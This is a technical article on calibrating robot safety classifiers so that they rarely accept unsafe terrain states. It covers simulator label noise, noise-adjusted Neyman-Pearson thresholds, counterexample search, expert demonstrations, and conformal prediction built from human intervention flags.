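A robot can also respond to an uncertain state by collecting more data before deciding. In *Controlling Robot Morphology from Incomplete Measurements* (2016), Pecka, Zimmermann, Reinštein and Svoboda deal with terrain that is partly hidden from the robot. Their controller averages over the missing measurements and evaluates an explicit safety condition. If the condition fails, the robot stops and probes the ground with its arm to obtain the missing data, whereas a classifier has to label a half-hidden slab from the measurements it already has.

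The paper on the pallet experiment remained a reference for flipper control, and Číhala and colleagues still cited it in October 2026. Newer studies often score how gently a robot crosses an obstacle. For example, *Manual, Semi or Fully Autonomous Flipper Control?* (2025) compares six control methods on 13 obstacles in the Gazebo simulator. Its quality measures include the shock to the robot and the distance between its body and the ground, with a score of zero when the underside touches. Such scores rank controllers, but labelling a run safe or unsafe also requires a cut-off.

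Pecka's group also kept working on the simulator. In 2017 it described a faster way to simulate tracks, and in 2018 a learned model that refines the simulator's output, according to abstracts in the publication list of the Czech Technical University in Prague. The 2017 method aims for "sufficiently plausible" simulation, which is a weaker requirement than caution because a plausible simulator may be right on average and still pass some unsafe policies.

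In a 2024 paper, Agishev and colleagues, including Pecka, Svoboda and Zimmermann, return to the shortage of unsafe examples. Their model predicts a robot's path from a camera image and the control commands, and they trained it on real drives over terrain ranging from vegetation to man-made obstacles. They note that real training data naturally contain no interactions that endanger the robot, so the situations where predictions matter most differ from those in the training set. They built geometry and physics into the model to help it generalise to such situations.

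## How do a simulator's wrong labels affect the bound?

The umbrella algorithm assumes that every label in the calibration set is correct, but no simulator's labels are guaranteed to be. Labeling safe states as unsafe usually makes the threshold stricter than necessary. If the simulator misses real dangers, the threshold can be too lenient, and the simulator's data don't reveal the error.

### How much a cautious simulator lets the classifier add

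Let q be the share of safe states among those that a cautious simulator labels unsafe. Let F be the classifier's true false negative rate and r the share of the wrongly rejected safe states that the classifier recovers by labelling them safe. The classifier then accepts this share of the simulator's "unsafe" states:

(1 − q)·F + q·r.

Calibrating on the simulator's labels keeps this sum at or below α. The first term can't be negative, so r is at most α/q. With α at 5% and q at 40%, the classifier can recover at most 12.5% of the wrongly rejected safe states, and it reaches that figure only if it accepts no unsafe states.

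Suppose the simulator labels 500 states unsafe, of which 300 are truly unsafe and 200 are safe. A 5% limit lets the classifier classify up to 25 of the 500 as safe, and the labels don't show which of those are truly unsafe.

| The 25 states that pass | True false negative rate | Safe states recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 safe | 0% | 12.5% |
| 15 unsafe, 10 safe | 5% | 5% |
| 25 unsafe | 8.3% | 0% |

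The true rate F stays within α if the classifier accepts the wrongly rejected safe states at least as often as the truly unsafe ones, because F is then no larger than the weighted average above, which is at most α. If the classifier accepts the unsafe states more often, F can rise to α/(1 − q), or 8.3% here. This could happen if the simulator rejects both rough gravel, which is safe, and smooth wet slabs, which are unsafe. The slabs look more like the flat ground that the simulator accepts, so the classifier may score them higher than the gravel.

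A small calibration set lowers the cap further. With 59 states and alpha and delta at 5%, an average of 1.7% of the simulator's "unsafe" states pass, so the classifier recovers at most 4.2% of the wrongly rejected safe states on average. With 1,000 states, it recovers at most 9.7% on average. A classifier that copied the simulator perfectly would recover none, since the extension contains only states on which the two disagree.

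Raising alpha loosens the cap but also weakens the protection. To recover half of the safe states at q = 40%, the engineer would have to let at least 20% of the simulator's "unsafe" states pass. If those were mostly states that are truly unsafe, the true false negative rate could reach 33%.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a similar result for conformal prediction. Their example is a fraud detector whose calibration set should contain only legitimate transactions but includes a few fraudulent ones. The false alarm rate stays within alpha on average if more than a fraction alpha of those fraudulent transactions score above the threshold. For the robot, the corresponding condition is that the classifier recovers more than a fraction alpha of the wrongly rejected safe states. Contamination made the error control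 too strict on all nine of their data sets.

Bashari and colleagues warn against deleting the highest-scoring "unsafe" states from the calibration set on the assumption that the simulator mislabelled them. Unless someone checks each state first, this also removes correctly labelled examples and can push the error rate above its limit. In the earlier example with two normal distributions, suppose that q is 40% and the engineer deletes the top 40% of scores. A threshold that lets 5% of the remaining states pass then has an actual false negative rate of about 16%.

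### The noise-adjusted umbrella algorithm

An engineer who knows how many labels are wrong can use a formula to correct for them. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) adds such a correction to the umbrella algorithm.

They assume class-conditional noise, meaning that label errors occur at random within each true class. The safe states that the simulator wrongly rejects are then a random sample of all safe states. The 12.5% cap therefore applies to all safe states, including those the simulator labelled correctly, so ignoring the noise makes the classifier reject many more safe states than it needs to. In the two-normals example with q at 40%, the ordinary umbrella threshold on a very large sample has a true false negative rate of about 0.1%, but it admits only 12% of safe states, compared with 64% if the labels were correct.

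For any threshold, let a be the share of states labelled unsafe that score above it, and b the share of states labelled safe that do. Both are easy to estimate from simulated data. For a cautious simulator, the true false negative rate is

F = a − (q/(1 − q))·(b − a).

At a threshold of 1.645 in the two-normals example, a is 28.5% and b is 63.9%. The correction subtracts about 23.5 percentage points from a, leaving a true rate of 5%. More than a quarter of the states labeled unsafe may pass because most of those that pass are actually safe.

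The general version also allows for a simulator that labels some unsafe states safe. If m₀ is the share of states labelled unsafe that are truly unsafe, and m₁ is the share of states labelled safe that are truly unsafe, the factor in front of (b − a) becomes (1 − m₀)/(m₀ − m₁). A cautious simulator has m₀ = 1 − q and m₁ = 0.

The adjusted algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the states labelled unsafe into three parts, for training, for candidate thresholds and for estimating the correction. Split the states labelled safe into two parts, for training and for the correction.
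2. Train a scoring classifier and rank the scores of the "unsafe" states in the threshold part.
3. For each rank, compute the smallest limit on a that the rank guarantees with probability 1 − delta, and subtract the estimated correction. If the estimated correction is negative, use zero.
4. Choose the lowest rank for which the result is at most alpha.

The guarantee is weaker than the original. Yao and colleagues prove that the true false negative rate exceeds alpha with probability at most delta plus several terms that shrink to zero as the samples grow. The proof requires that states labelled safe tend to score higher than states labelled unsafe, that the score densities stay within fixed bounds, and that the engineer aims for alpha − ε instead of alpha. The extra terms shrink slowly. With q at 40% and ε at one percentage point, bringing just one of these terms below 1% takes about 190,000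 "unsafe" states in the correction part. Yao and colleagues recommend setting ε to zero in practice, because their simulations gave almost the same results either way.

They tested the method with alpha and delta both at 10%, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. In one simulation, they drew three measurements per example from normal distributions, with 10% of the labels in each class wrong. In another test, they used 4,601 emails and flipped labels at random so that 5% in each class were wrong. The error they wanted to limit there was sending genuine mail to the spam folder.

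| Experiment | Runs above the limit, ordinary | Runs above the limit, adjusted | False positives, ordinary | False positives, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2,000 examples per label | 0% | 9.9% | 37.5% | 20.5% |
| Emails, support vector machine | 0.4% | 9.3% | 21.8% | 18.3% |
| Emails, random forest | 0% | 8.0% | 15.2% | 12.0% |

The adjusted algorithm used nearly all of the 10% risk that the user had allowed and, in return, made fewer of the less serious errors. In the email test, this means that it let less spam through as genuine mail. On a set of photographs where the task was to avoid missing vehicles, it broke the limit in 9.9% of runs. In all these tests, the researchers created the noise themselves and gave the algorithm the exact noise rates, so the noise met the assumption by construction.

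### What happens when the noise rate is wrong

Overestimating the noise is the dangerous mistake, because the correction then credits the classifier with recovering safe states that were really unsafe. The two-normals example shows the effect on a very large sample, with alpha at 5% and a true q of 40%:

| Value of q that the engineer enters | True false negative rate | Safe states admitted |
|---|---|---|
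| 0% (no correction) | 0.1% | 12% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 19% |
| 40% | 5.0% | 64% |
| 50% | 18.6% | 87% |

When the share of wrong labels is overestimated, more data make violations of the limit more common. In one simulation by Yao and colleagues, 5% of the labels in each class were wrong, but the algorithm was given a rate of 7%. With 200 examples per label, 13.6% of the classifiers broke the limit. With 2,000, 46.2% did, because the larger sample brought them closer to the wrong target. When the algorithm was given 3% instead, the same increase in sample size reduced violations from 5.5% to 0.5%.

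The algorithm needs an estimate that is almost certainly no higher than the true noise rate, and Yao and colleagues leave it to domain experts to supply one. Unbiased estimates are not enough, because they are too high about half the time. In a simulation that used them, about 20% of the classifiers broke the limit instead of the permitted 10%. Larger samples improved the estimates but did not reduce the violations. With an existing method for estimating noise rates from the data, up to 96% of runs broke the limit.

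The labels alone can't determine q, the share of states labelled "unsafe" that are actually safe. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, show that different noise rates can produce the same labelled data. Suppose a simulator's "safe" states are all on gravel, while its "unsafe" states are 40% on gravel and 60% on loose rubble. If gravel is always safe and rubble never is, q is 40%. But the same labels also arise if q is 20% and a quarter of the truly unsafe states are on gravel, since 0.8 × 25% + 20% = 40%. A classifier that admits all gravel has a false negative rate of 0% in the first case and 25% in the second.

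Zhang and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming that the logarithm of the two distributions' likelihood ratio is a weighted sum of chosen features, none of them redundant. Their method estimates the noise rates and the classifier together, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. An engineer can therefore use it without knowing the noise rates, but must trust the formula for the ratio even in regions where the simulator never gave a correct label.

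### Caution is not random noise

Both methods assume that, among states of the same true class, the simulator's mistakes don't depend on the state's measurements. A cautious simulator breaks this assumption by design. A simulator set to the worst plausible grip will rarely reject flat ground by mistake, but it will reject many slopes that the robot could climb. Yao and colleagues leave this kind of noise to future work.

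The violation is likely to be in the unsafe direction. The formula for F assumes that the wrongly rejected safe states pass as often as the states labelled safe, at rate b. In practice they resemble unsafe states more closely, so their true pass rate r is probably lower. The corrected estimate of F is then too low by

q·(b − r)/(1 − q).

For example, if q is 40%, b is 90% and r is 50%, the estimate is 27 percentage points too low, so a classifier that appears to meet a 5% limit accepts almost 32% of the unsafe states. Without the correction, the limit holds under a milder condition, that r is at least F. The ordinary umbrella threshold is therefore safer for a cautious simulator whose errors nobody has checked, though it extends the region very little.

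### Dangers that the simulator misses

Suppose now that the simulator labels some unsafe states safe. A calibration set of simulated unsafe states contains only dangers that the simulator recognises. If h is the share of truly unsafe states that it misses, then

true false negative rate = (1 − h)·(rate on recognised dangers) + h·(rate on missed dangers).

Calibration limits only how often the classifier accepts dangerous cases that the simulator recognised. The missed cases are labelled "safe" in the training data, so the classifier learns to accept them and similar cases. If the simulator misses 10% of dangerous cases (h = 10%), and the classifier accepts all of those and 5% of the rest, it accepts 14.5% of dangerous cases overall.

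Additional simulated runs don't reveal wrong labels. A simulator that wrongly fixes every slab to the ground produces the same states and labels as a correct simulator of rubble where the slabs really are fixed, so no calculation on those data can detect the error.

The noise-adjusted algorithm offers no protection either. If every "unsafe" label is right, m₀ equals 1 and the correction is zero, whatever the value of m₁. A zero correction is appropriate when the simulator misses dangers at random, because the recognised dangers are then a fair sample of all dangers, and the classifier passes the missed ones as safe at the same rate. But a missing physical effect hides one type of danger completely, so the recognised dangers are no longer a fair sample.

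An engineer with a reliable upper bound on h could set a stricter limit. To keep the overall rate at 5% when h is 2% and every missed danger passes, the classifier may accept at most 3.1% of the recognised dangers. If h is above 5%, the classifier can meet the 5% limit only by rejecting some of the missed dangers. Estimating h requires states known to be unsafe from a source other than the simulator.

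### Searching the simulator for false negatives

The umbrella algorithm controls how often false negatives occur but does not look for individual ones. If the simulator can label any state on request, an engineer can search for states that the classifier wrongly predicts are safe and retrain the classifier on those states.

Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018), in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, did this for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches between modes. They call a state positive if the system can reach an unsafe state from it within a fixed time, so their false negatives are dangerous too. They label states with a simulator if the system is deterministic, and otherwise with a program that tries to prove whether an unsafe state is reachable.

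The tests covered six systems: a spiking neuron, an inverted pendulum on a cart, a quadcopter, a cruise control, an engine powertrain and a helicopter. Most classifiers were trained on 20,000 states, and the test sets had 10,000. Small neural networks with three hidden layers generally did better than support vector machines. On the powertrain, for instance, false negatives made up 1.28% of all test states for one such network and 3.48% for the support vector machine.

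To reduce these errors, Phan and colleagues searched for states where the network's output differs most from the true label. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates so far. They then added the false negatives it found to the training set, trained the network further, and searched again.

| System | False negatives before | Outcome | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
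| Neuron | 0.12% | The search found no more | 5–10 |
| Quadcopter | 0.04% | The search found no more | 5–10 |
| Powertrain | 0.33% | 0.15% | 150 |

The search also eventually found no more false negatives for the helicopter network, which was trained on a million states. For the powertrain network, the search still found about 70 false negatives per round, and false positives rose from 0.48% to 2.89%. Lowering the powertrain network's threshold for calling a state unsafe, without retraining, reduced false negatives from 0.33% to 0.21% but also reduced accuracy by 0.1%.

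These percentages are shares of all test states, so they are smaller than false negative rates, which are shares of the unsafe states only. Half the neuron's test states were unsafe, so its 0.12% corresponds to a false negative rate of about 0.24%. If only 5% of the powertrain's test states were unsafe, its 0.15% would correspond to a rate of 3%.

Phan and colleagues prove that, under demanding assumptions, the false negatives eventually disappear with high probability. The network must classify every unsafe training state correctly after each round, its false positive rate must be no higher on training states than on new ones, and the search must find a false negative whenever one exists. They acknowledge that these conditions may be difficult to guarantee. A genetic algorithm can miss false negatives, so a search that finds none does not prove that none remain.

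The states that the search finds belong in the training set, not the calibration set. They score low after retraining, so including them in calibration would allow other unsafe states to pass. Suppose an engineer adds 41 of them to 59 fresh calibration states. The umbrella algorithm then allows one of the 100 states to pass, instead of none with 59. If all 41 score low, the chance that the true rate exceeds 5% rises from just under 5% to about 20%. The engineer should finish the search and the last retraining before drawing a fresh calibration set.

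If the simulator is cautious, this search also shrinks the extension. Suppose the robot can climb a gravel slope that the simulator labels unsafe. When the classifier adds the slope to the safe region, the search counts it as a false negative, and retraining removes it. If this process continues to its end, only the region that the simulator already labeled safe remains. The method suits a simulator whose "unsafe" labels are accurate. It can't reveal dangers that the simulator misses, because the simulator labels every state that the search proposes.

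### Counterexamples that narrow the simulator's caution

Counterexamples can also help improve the assumptions behind a safety check. In *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, Chen, Dathathri and colleagues (2020) consider a controller that is safe against everything its surroundings really do but not against everything that is physically possible. They train a support vector machine to separate behaviour that can occur from behaviour that can't. A positive in their paper is behaviour that can occur, so a false negative is real behaviour that the classifier rules out and the safety check then ignores.

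The procedure starts with observed behaviour and assumes only physical limits. A search program looks for permitted behaviour that makes the controller fail, and moments from those failures become negative examples. The support vector machine then draws a tighter boundary that excludes as many of them as it can while keeping every observed behaviour inside. These steps repeat until the program finds no more failures.

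In one test, a simulated robot had to stay within communication range of another robot with an unknown controller, and the search found no further failures after five updates. The other test, which took four rounds, checked a self-driving car's lane change in front of a human driver, using records from a programme with more than 50 million miles of ordinary driving. When Chen and colleagues removed the collision-avoidance rule from the controller, the search found a crash. They report no error rates before or after the updates, so the experiments show that the loop can finish but not how often the final boundary excludes real behaviour.

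They do give a theoretical bound on that error. If the N observed behaviours are independent draws from one distribution and the machine uses p features, the probability that it wrongly excludes more than a share ε of future behaviour is at most

Σ C(N, j)·ε^j·(1 − ε)^(N−j), where j runs from 0 to p + 2.

With ten features, keeping both ε and this probability at 5% takes about 390 observations, compared with 59 for the umbrella algorithm. Successive moments from one drive are not independent, so they count as fewer observations. The theorem also assumes the negative examples are fixed, but after the first round they depend on a boundary that the machine fitted to the same observations. Using fresh observations for the final fit would avoid this dependence.

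For the search-and-rescue robot, the same idea could reduce q in the simulator itself. If measurements showed that the tracks' grip on gravel never falls below a certain value, the simulator could stop testing lower values and would reject fewer safe slopes. But if the learned boundary excluded a grip value that does occur, the simulator would label some dangerous slopes safe, and calibration on its labels would not detect these errors.

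## What can expert examples add?

An expert can supply evidence about dangers that a simulator leaves out. For example, an experienced operator knows that a loose slab can tip over, even if the simulator fixes every slab to the ground. This knowledge can help engineers keep the false negative rate below alpha, but to check that rate they need the expert's examples of unsafe states as well as safe ones.

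### Three kinds of expert input

A demonstration is a recording of an expert carrying out the task. A careful expert avoids danger, so nearly all the recorded states are safe. An engineer can also pick states for the expert to label as safe or unsafe. The hand-made examples in the 2015 Prague proposal could be demonstrations or labelled states. Finally, experts can flag unsafe behaviour by watching the robot and stopping it when it becomes unsafe.

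The false negative rate is the share of unsafe states that the classifier accepts, so demonstrations without unsafe states can't reveal it. Suppose an expert drives the Prague robot across rubble and always steers around loose slabs. If the classifier rejects 3% of held-out states from these recordings, that estimates its false positive rate. The expert may have avoided the slabs because they are dangerous or because the gravel was quicker, and the recordings would look the same either way, however many there were. A classifier that accepts the slabs makes many false negatives in the first case and none in the second.

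Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, describe two ways a learning agent can go wrong when it doesn't know the constraints. It may avoid everything the expert did not do, which makes it very conservative, or it may cross states of unknown safety because it expects a high reward. Their algorithm trains a network to estimate how likely a state is to belong among the demonstrated ones. The algorithm then tries to keep the expected reward of acting in an unfamiliar state below what the expert achieved from the most similar demonstrated state. This discourages the agent from entering unfamiliar states, but a state's similarity to a demonstration does not measure how dangerous it is.

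### Treating visited states as safe

The most direct approach is to treat the region that the expert visited as safe and everything else as off limits. Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2018), in *Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations*, draw the boundary with a one-class support vector machine, which needs training examples from only one class. They assume that the expert never enters an unsafe state. Training solves

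minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νm))·Σ ξ_i − ρ, subject to w·φ(x_i) ≥ ρ − ξ_i.

Here m is the number of demonstrated states, φ(x) is the larger set of features that the kernel represents, and ξ_i ≥ 0 is the slack. A state lies in the region if its score, w·φ(x) − ρ, is at least zero. With a Gaussian kernel, w·φ(x) approaches zero far from the demonstrations and the score becomes negative, so the one-class machine rejects unfamiliar states that a two-class machine may accept.

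The number ν sets roughly what share of the demonstrated states may fall outside the boundary. Lee and colleagues set it to 5% in one experiment. The demonstrated states are all safe, so ν controls a false positive rate, and setting it to 5% is not the same as setting alpha to 5%.

A single boundary can also cut off states that the expert visits only briefly. If every run lasts 100 steps and begins in a separate starting area, the starting states make up 1% of the data, and a boundary that leaves out 5% may exclude all of them. Lee and colleagues therefore propose a separate machine for each time step. This can help if the demonstrations have the same timing. Otherwise, the method may need up to 100 times as much data in this example.

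In use, the robot follows a policy learned from the demonstrations as long as its score is high compared with the size of its next movement. Closer to the boundary, it makes a tiny random movement, then continues in that direction if the score rises and turns back if it doesn't. The permitted movements shrink as the score approaches zero, so in the worst case the robot stops.

Lee and colleagues prove that the robot never enters an unsafe state if it comes to rest after each step, a small command causes only a small change in state, and the estimated region contains no unsafe states. The proof therefore assumes, rather than proves, that the region's boundary has a false negative rate of zero.

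In a simulated test, a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a goal without touching two forbidden areas. The expert, also a learned policy, supplied 120 demonstrations per trial. Averaged over different amounts of this data, the recovery method caused 83% fewer collisions than the learned policy alone, but the robot completed the task 65% as often.

Lee and colleagues also had a da Vinci surgical robot follow a red line on gauze while a moving platform disturbed the gauze. The more than 50 demonstrations included no such disturbances. A run counted as a collision if the tip strayed more than 4 mm from the line. The recovery method reduced collisions from 76% to 12% of runs and raised completed runs from 24% to 52%. In the other 36% of runs with recovery, the robot neither collided nor finished. The platform moves the gauze regardless of the robot's commands, which breaks a condition of the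 proof, so the 12% collision rate doesn't show whether the estimated region contained unsafe states.

### What an expert's detours reveal

If an expert takes a detour when a shorter path leads to the same goal, something on the shorter path may be dangerous. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses this idea to find unsafe states without anyone having to visit them. The method assumes that the expert's path minimizes some quantity, such as path length, among all safe paths. Engineers must know how to calculate this quantity and which movements the robot can make. If the robot could reach the same goal by a path with a lower value, that path must pass through an unsafe state.

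The method divides the space into cells and marks every cell on a demonstrated path as safe. Each lower-cost path must contain at least one unsafe cell. If a lower-cost path crosses 20 cells that no demonstration covers, it gives little information about which of them is unsafe. The method therefore also tries paths that copy the demonstration except at a single point. If such a path has a lower cost, the changed point must be unsafe.

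In one test, the expert had to cross a grid of 25 cells while staying out of a U-shaped area. Before the first demonstration, there are about 33.6 million possible combinations of safe and unsafe cells. The table shows how many remain possible as demonstrations accumulate:

| Demonstrations | Using only the demonstrated paths | Also using the cheaper paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
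| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

Together, the four demonstrations cover 17 cells. The lower-cost paths show that six of the other eight are unsafe. At least one of the remaining two is also unsafe, but no task on this grid can show which.

Chou and colleagues guarantee that every cell their method marks as certainly unsafe is truly unsafe, provided the grid and time steps are fine enough. This rules out false positives among the marked cells but does not limit false negatives, so the method can miss many unsafe cells. In their larger tests, it tended to find much less than the full unsafe area. For example, the method can't single out the states along a long straight edge, because no shorter path enters the unsafe area at just one point there.

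An engineer who wants no false negatives could admit only cells that are safe in all the remaining combinations. These are exactly the demonstrated cells, because a path that scores better than the demonstration can be used to prove a cell unsafe but never safe. Extending the region further requires another assumption, such as a preference for smooth boundaries, and Chou and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover the results they obtain this way.

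The choice of measurements can also extend the region. In another test, a simulated robot on hilly ground slipped wherever the slope reached 0.05. When Chou and colleagues described each state only by its slope, their method recovered this limit exactly from one demonstration produced by a planning program. The limit then applies to every hillside, including those the expert never visited. But on real ground, a gentle slope of loose gravel could make the robot slip, and a classifier that uses only the slope would label it safe.

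Human experts rarely take the lowest-cost path. In a driving-simulator test with people, Chou and colleagues treated a path as certainly unsafe only if its cost was below 90% of the cost of the driver's path. Between 90% and 100%, the probability they assigned to a path being unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0, so a path with a 5% lower cost counted as unsafe with a probability of 50%. The reconstructed unsafe area was less accurate than in any of their other experiments.

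### Labels for a control barrier function

A comparison with expert behaviour can also supply labels for simulated states. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use such labels to train a control barrier function. This function, B, gives each state a number, and the safety region consists of all states with B(x) ≥ 0. For every state in this region and slightly beyond it, at least one available control must satisfy

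dB/dt + a(B(x)) ≥ 0,

where dB/dt is the rate at which B changes under that control and a is an increasing function with a(0) = 0. Well inside the region, B may fall. At the edge, where B is zero, the control must stop it from falling. A controller that always picks such a control therefore keeps the robot inside. Engineers can use the function as a safety filter. When the usual controller picks a control that breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest one that doesn't.

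The filter protects the robot only if the region contains no failures, and some failures are hard to define. Yang and Sibai give the example of tailgating in road traffic. Their solution is inverse constraint learning, which infers a constraint from the difference between what an expert does and what a controller would do without that constraint. They assume that engineers know how the system moves, that the expert follows a known reference controller except where safety requires otherwise, and that the demonstrations cover the safe states well. The procedure repeats four steps:

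1. Run the reference controller in simulation and label each state with the current version of a learned constraint function. At first, this function labels every state safe.
2. Train the barrier function on these labels.
3. Run the reference controller again, with the barrier function as a filter.
4. Train the constraint function to give high values to the states visited in step 3 and low values to the states that the expert visited.

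The method gives high values to states that the filter allows but the expert avoids, and it counts states with values at or above a threshold as unsafe. To save time in their main tests, Yang and Sibai skipped step 2 until the last round and searched a grid of possible controls instead. If the expert avoids a safe state for some other reason, the method may label it unsafe, a false positive.

They tested the method in four simulated environments, with other controllers as the experts. The table compares the learned labels with correct ones and gives the average percentage of runs that ended in a collision and the percentage that reached the goal:

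| Environment | Learned labels: collisions / successes | Correct labels: collisions / successes |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot with a round obstacle | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car with a square obstacle | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor near the ground | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

The method did better overall than two earlier ways of learning barrier functions from demonstrations, one of which crashed the quadrotor in 75% of runs. Yang and Sibai describe the results as comparable to those with correct labels, which is fair for the pendulum, but with the quadrotor the learned labels led to about eleven times as many collisions. The shortcut caused part of this gap, since training the barrier function in every round reduced the quadrotor's collision rate to 9.3%.

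None of these figures is a false negative rate, and the method doesn't guarantee one. Yang and Sibai cite a proof that an ideal version of inverse constraint learning would identify exactly the states from which no controller can avoid failure, but the proof doesn't cover a network trained on limited data. The results depend heavily on the constraint function's threshold, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the four environments. Yang and Sibai suggest trying several values on validation data. To choose a threshold that keeps the false negative rate at or below a limit alpha, an engineer would need reliably labeled unsafe states, which the demonstrations do not contain.

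### Turning flags into a region

Flags do supply unsafe states. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches a robot's runs, in simulation if necessary, and stops any run that becomes unsafe. The method records the state at which the person intervened as an error state. Since each run contributes at most one, the error states are independent if the runs are. An expert can also flag a simulated robot for driving onto a loose slab that the simulator wrongly holds in place.

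The score of a state x is

s(x) = (distance to the nearest error state)² − (distance to the nearest safe state)².

Feldman and colleagues show that this score approximates the log-likelihood ratio if each density is estimated as a sum of narrow bell curves centred on the examples. Thresholding the score therefore approximates the Neyman-Pearson rule.

To set the threshold for a limit alpha with N error states, the method scores each error state using only the other N − 1 error states and the safe ones. It then sorts the scores and uses the one at the usual conformal rank, (N + 1)(1 − alpha) rounded up, as the threshold. A new state that scores at or below the threshold belongs to the suspected unsafe region, and everything outside that region forms the safety region.

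Unlike the umbrella algorithm, this method can use every error state for both training and calibration, because it leaves each error state out of that state's own score. The full ranking argument behind conformal prediction would also include the new state when scoring the old ones. Leaving the new state out can only raise the old states' scores, and therefore the threshold, so the suspected region is at least as large as the argument requires.

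On average, the region contains at least a fraction 1 − alpha of future error states. As in ordinary conformal prediction, the guarantee holds only on average, and a 5% limit on the false negative rate requires at least 19 error states. With 25 error states and alpha at 20%, the average false negative rate is between about 12% and 20%. With 25 held-out error states at the same rank, the true rate would exceed 20% about 42% of the time. For a method that reuses its data, this figure is a rough guide to the risk.

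The limit also applies to whole runs. If a run ends in an error state, the probability that no warning came at any point in the run is at most alpha, because a run without any warning has none at its final state.

### Tests with quadcopters

In the first simulation, a quadcopter flew to a goal without knowing about four obstacles. It crashed in 52% of runs, and the program labelled crashes automatically. Feldman and colleagues built a warning system from 25 of these crashes, with alpha set to 20%. In a demonstration with 50 new flights, the system often raised warnings and no flight ended in a crash.

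The nearest-neighbour method was also compared with random forests, support vector machines and neural networks over 20 repetitions. Controlling the miss rate of these other classifiers required reserving 10 of the 25 crashes for calibration, which left 15 for training. At a given miss rate, the nearest-neighbour method gave fewer false alarms than all of them except a random forest that weighted the two classes equally, which did about as well.

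For a second simulation, one of the researchers watched 200 flights towards a gate and stopped 45 that seemed about to miss it. The system had only camera images, so the group compressed each image into 400 numbers. They tried several compression methods and tested each with 30 flagged and 100 safe flights. The average rate of missed detections stayed below the chosen limit with every method, but the number of false alarms varied.

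A warning system can also change what the robot does. In the simulation with obstacles, Feldman and colleagues had the quadcopter return to a previously recorded safe path whenever its plan entered the suspected region. With 25 error states and alpha at 10%, the crash rate over 50 flights fell from 52% to 14%. When the quadcopter instead planned every flight around the region, it still crashed in 32% of them. Its remaining crashes moved outside the region, so the limit for the original crashes no longer applied.

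Before the tests on a real quadcopter, a researcher watched 100 simulated flights and flagged 52 for behaviour such as flying through a ladder or too low over a table. The group wanted to limit unsafe behaviour to 5% of flights, so it set alpha to 0.05/0.52, or about 9.6%. This calculation assumes that nearly all remaining failures come from missed warnings. The real quadcopter then made 30 flights, five for each of six combinations of start and goal. It avoided some of the flagged behaviour, such as flying through the ladder, but occasionally entered the suspected region. Thirty flights are too few to confirm the 5% target, because even if all of them had been safe, the 95% upper limit on the unsafe share would be 9.5%.

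An engineer who needs a guarantee with a stated delta could combine the same flags with the umbrella algorithm. If the engineer used 26 of the 52 error states to train the score and the other 26 to calibrate the threshold, the strictest limit available at delta = 5% would be about 11%.

### Biased selection of examples

Calibration on expert examples works only if the unsafe ones are a fair sample of those the robot will meet. This condition can easily fail when someone chooses which states to label. In the two-normals example, suppose the expert picks only obvious dangers, with scores below 1. On a very large sample, the threshold that accepts 5% of them is 0.84, which accepts 20% of all unsafe states. If the engineer instead asks only about doubtful cases and the unsafe ones all score above 0, the threshold rises to 1.96. The classifier then accepts only 2.5% of all unsafe states, but it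 rejects 48% of safe states, compared with 36% under a fair sample.

Doubtful cases are useful for training because they show where the boundary lies. For calibration, the engineer should instead draw states at random from those the robot is likely to meet, have the expert label them all, and keep the unsafe ones. Collecting 59 unsafe states this way takes about 295 labels if 20% of states are unsafe, and about 1,180 if 5% are. Like doubtful cases, the unsafe states that Chou and colleagues infer from detours are unsuitable for calibration because they aren't a random sample of unsafe states. If a robot moves at most 5 cm per step, every state their method can prove unsafe lies within 5 cm of the edge of the unsafe area.

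Flags are biased towards the failures of the policy that the person watched. Feldman and colleagues tested the effect of this bias by changing how often the quadcopter started in each half of the room, with alpha set to 5%. The miss rate stayed near 5% for every mix of test flights when the flagged flights came from both halves, even in a ratio of one to three. But when all the flagged flights came from one half, the miss rate rose sharply as more test flights started in the other half.

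Their bound on this effect uses the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions of error states give to any set of states. The share of error states in the suspected region is then, on average, at least

1 − alpha − (N/(N + 1))·(2d − d²).

The paper states this as an upper bound, but its proof gives a lower bound. If 20% of failures in use are of a type the person never saw, d can be as large as 0.2. With 25 error states and alpha at 5%, the guaranteed limit on the average miss rate then rises from 5% to about 40%.

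### Expert mistakes

An expert can pass through a dangerous state unharmed by luck. If a slab tips over once in ten crossings, a recording of one successful crossing makes it look safe. A one-class machine will probably include the slab in its safe region, and the method of Chou and colleagues marks it as certainly safe. Neither method has unsafe examples that could correct the mistake.

A person who stops runs too early adds safe states to the error states. Like a cautious simulator, this usually makes the region smaller than necessary. Early flags can also be deliberate, because the robot needs time to react to a warning. If the person tends to react late, engineers can mark a state from several time steps earlier instead. Dangers that the person doesn't notice are harder to deal with, because they never become error states and the limit doesn't cover them. Those runs may even add unsafe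 states to the safe examples.

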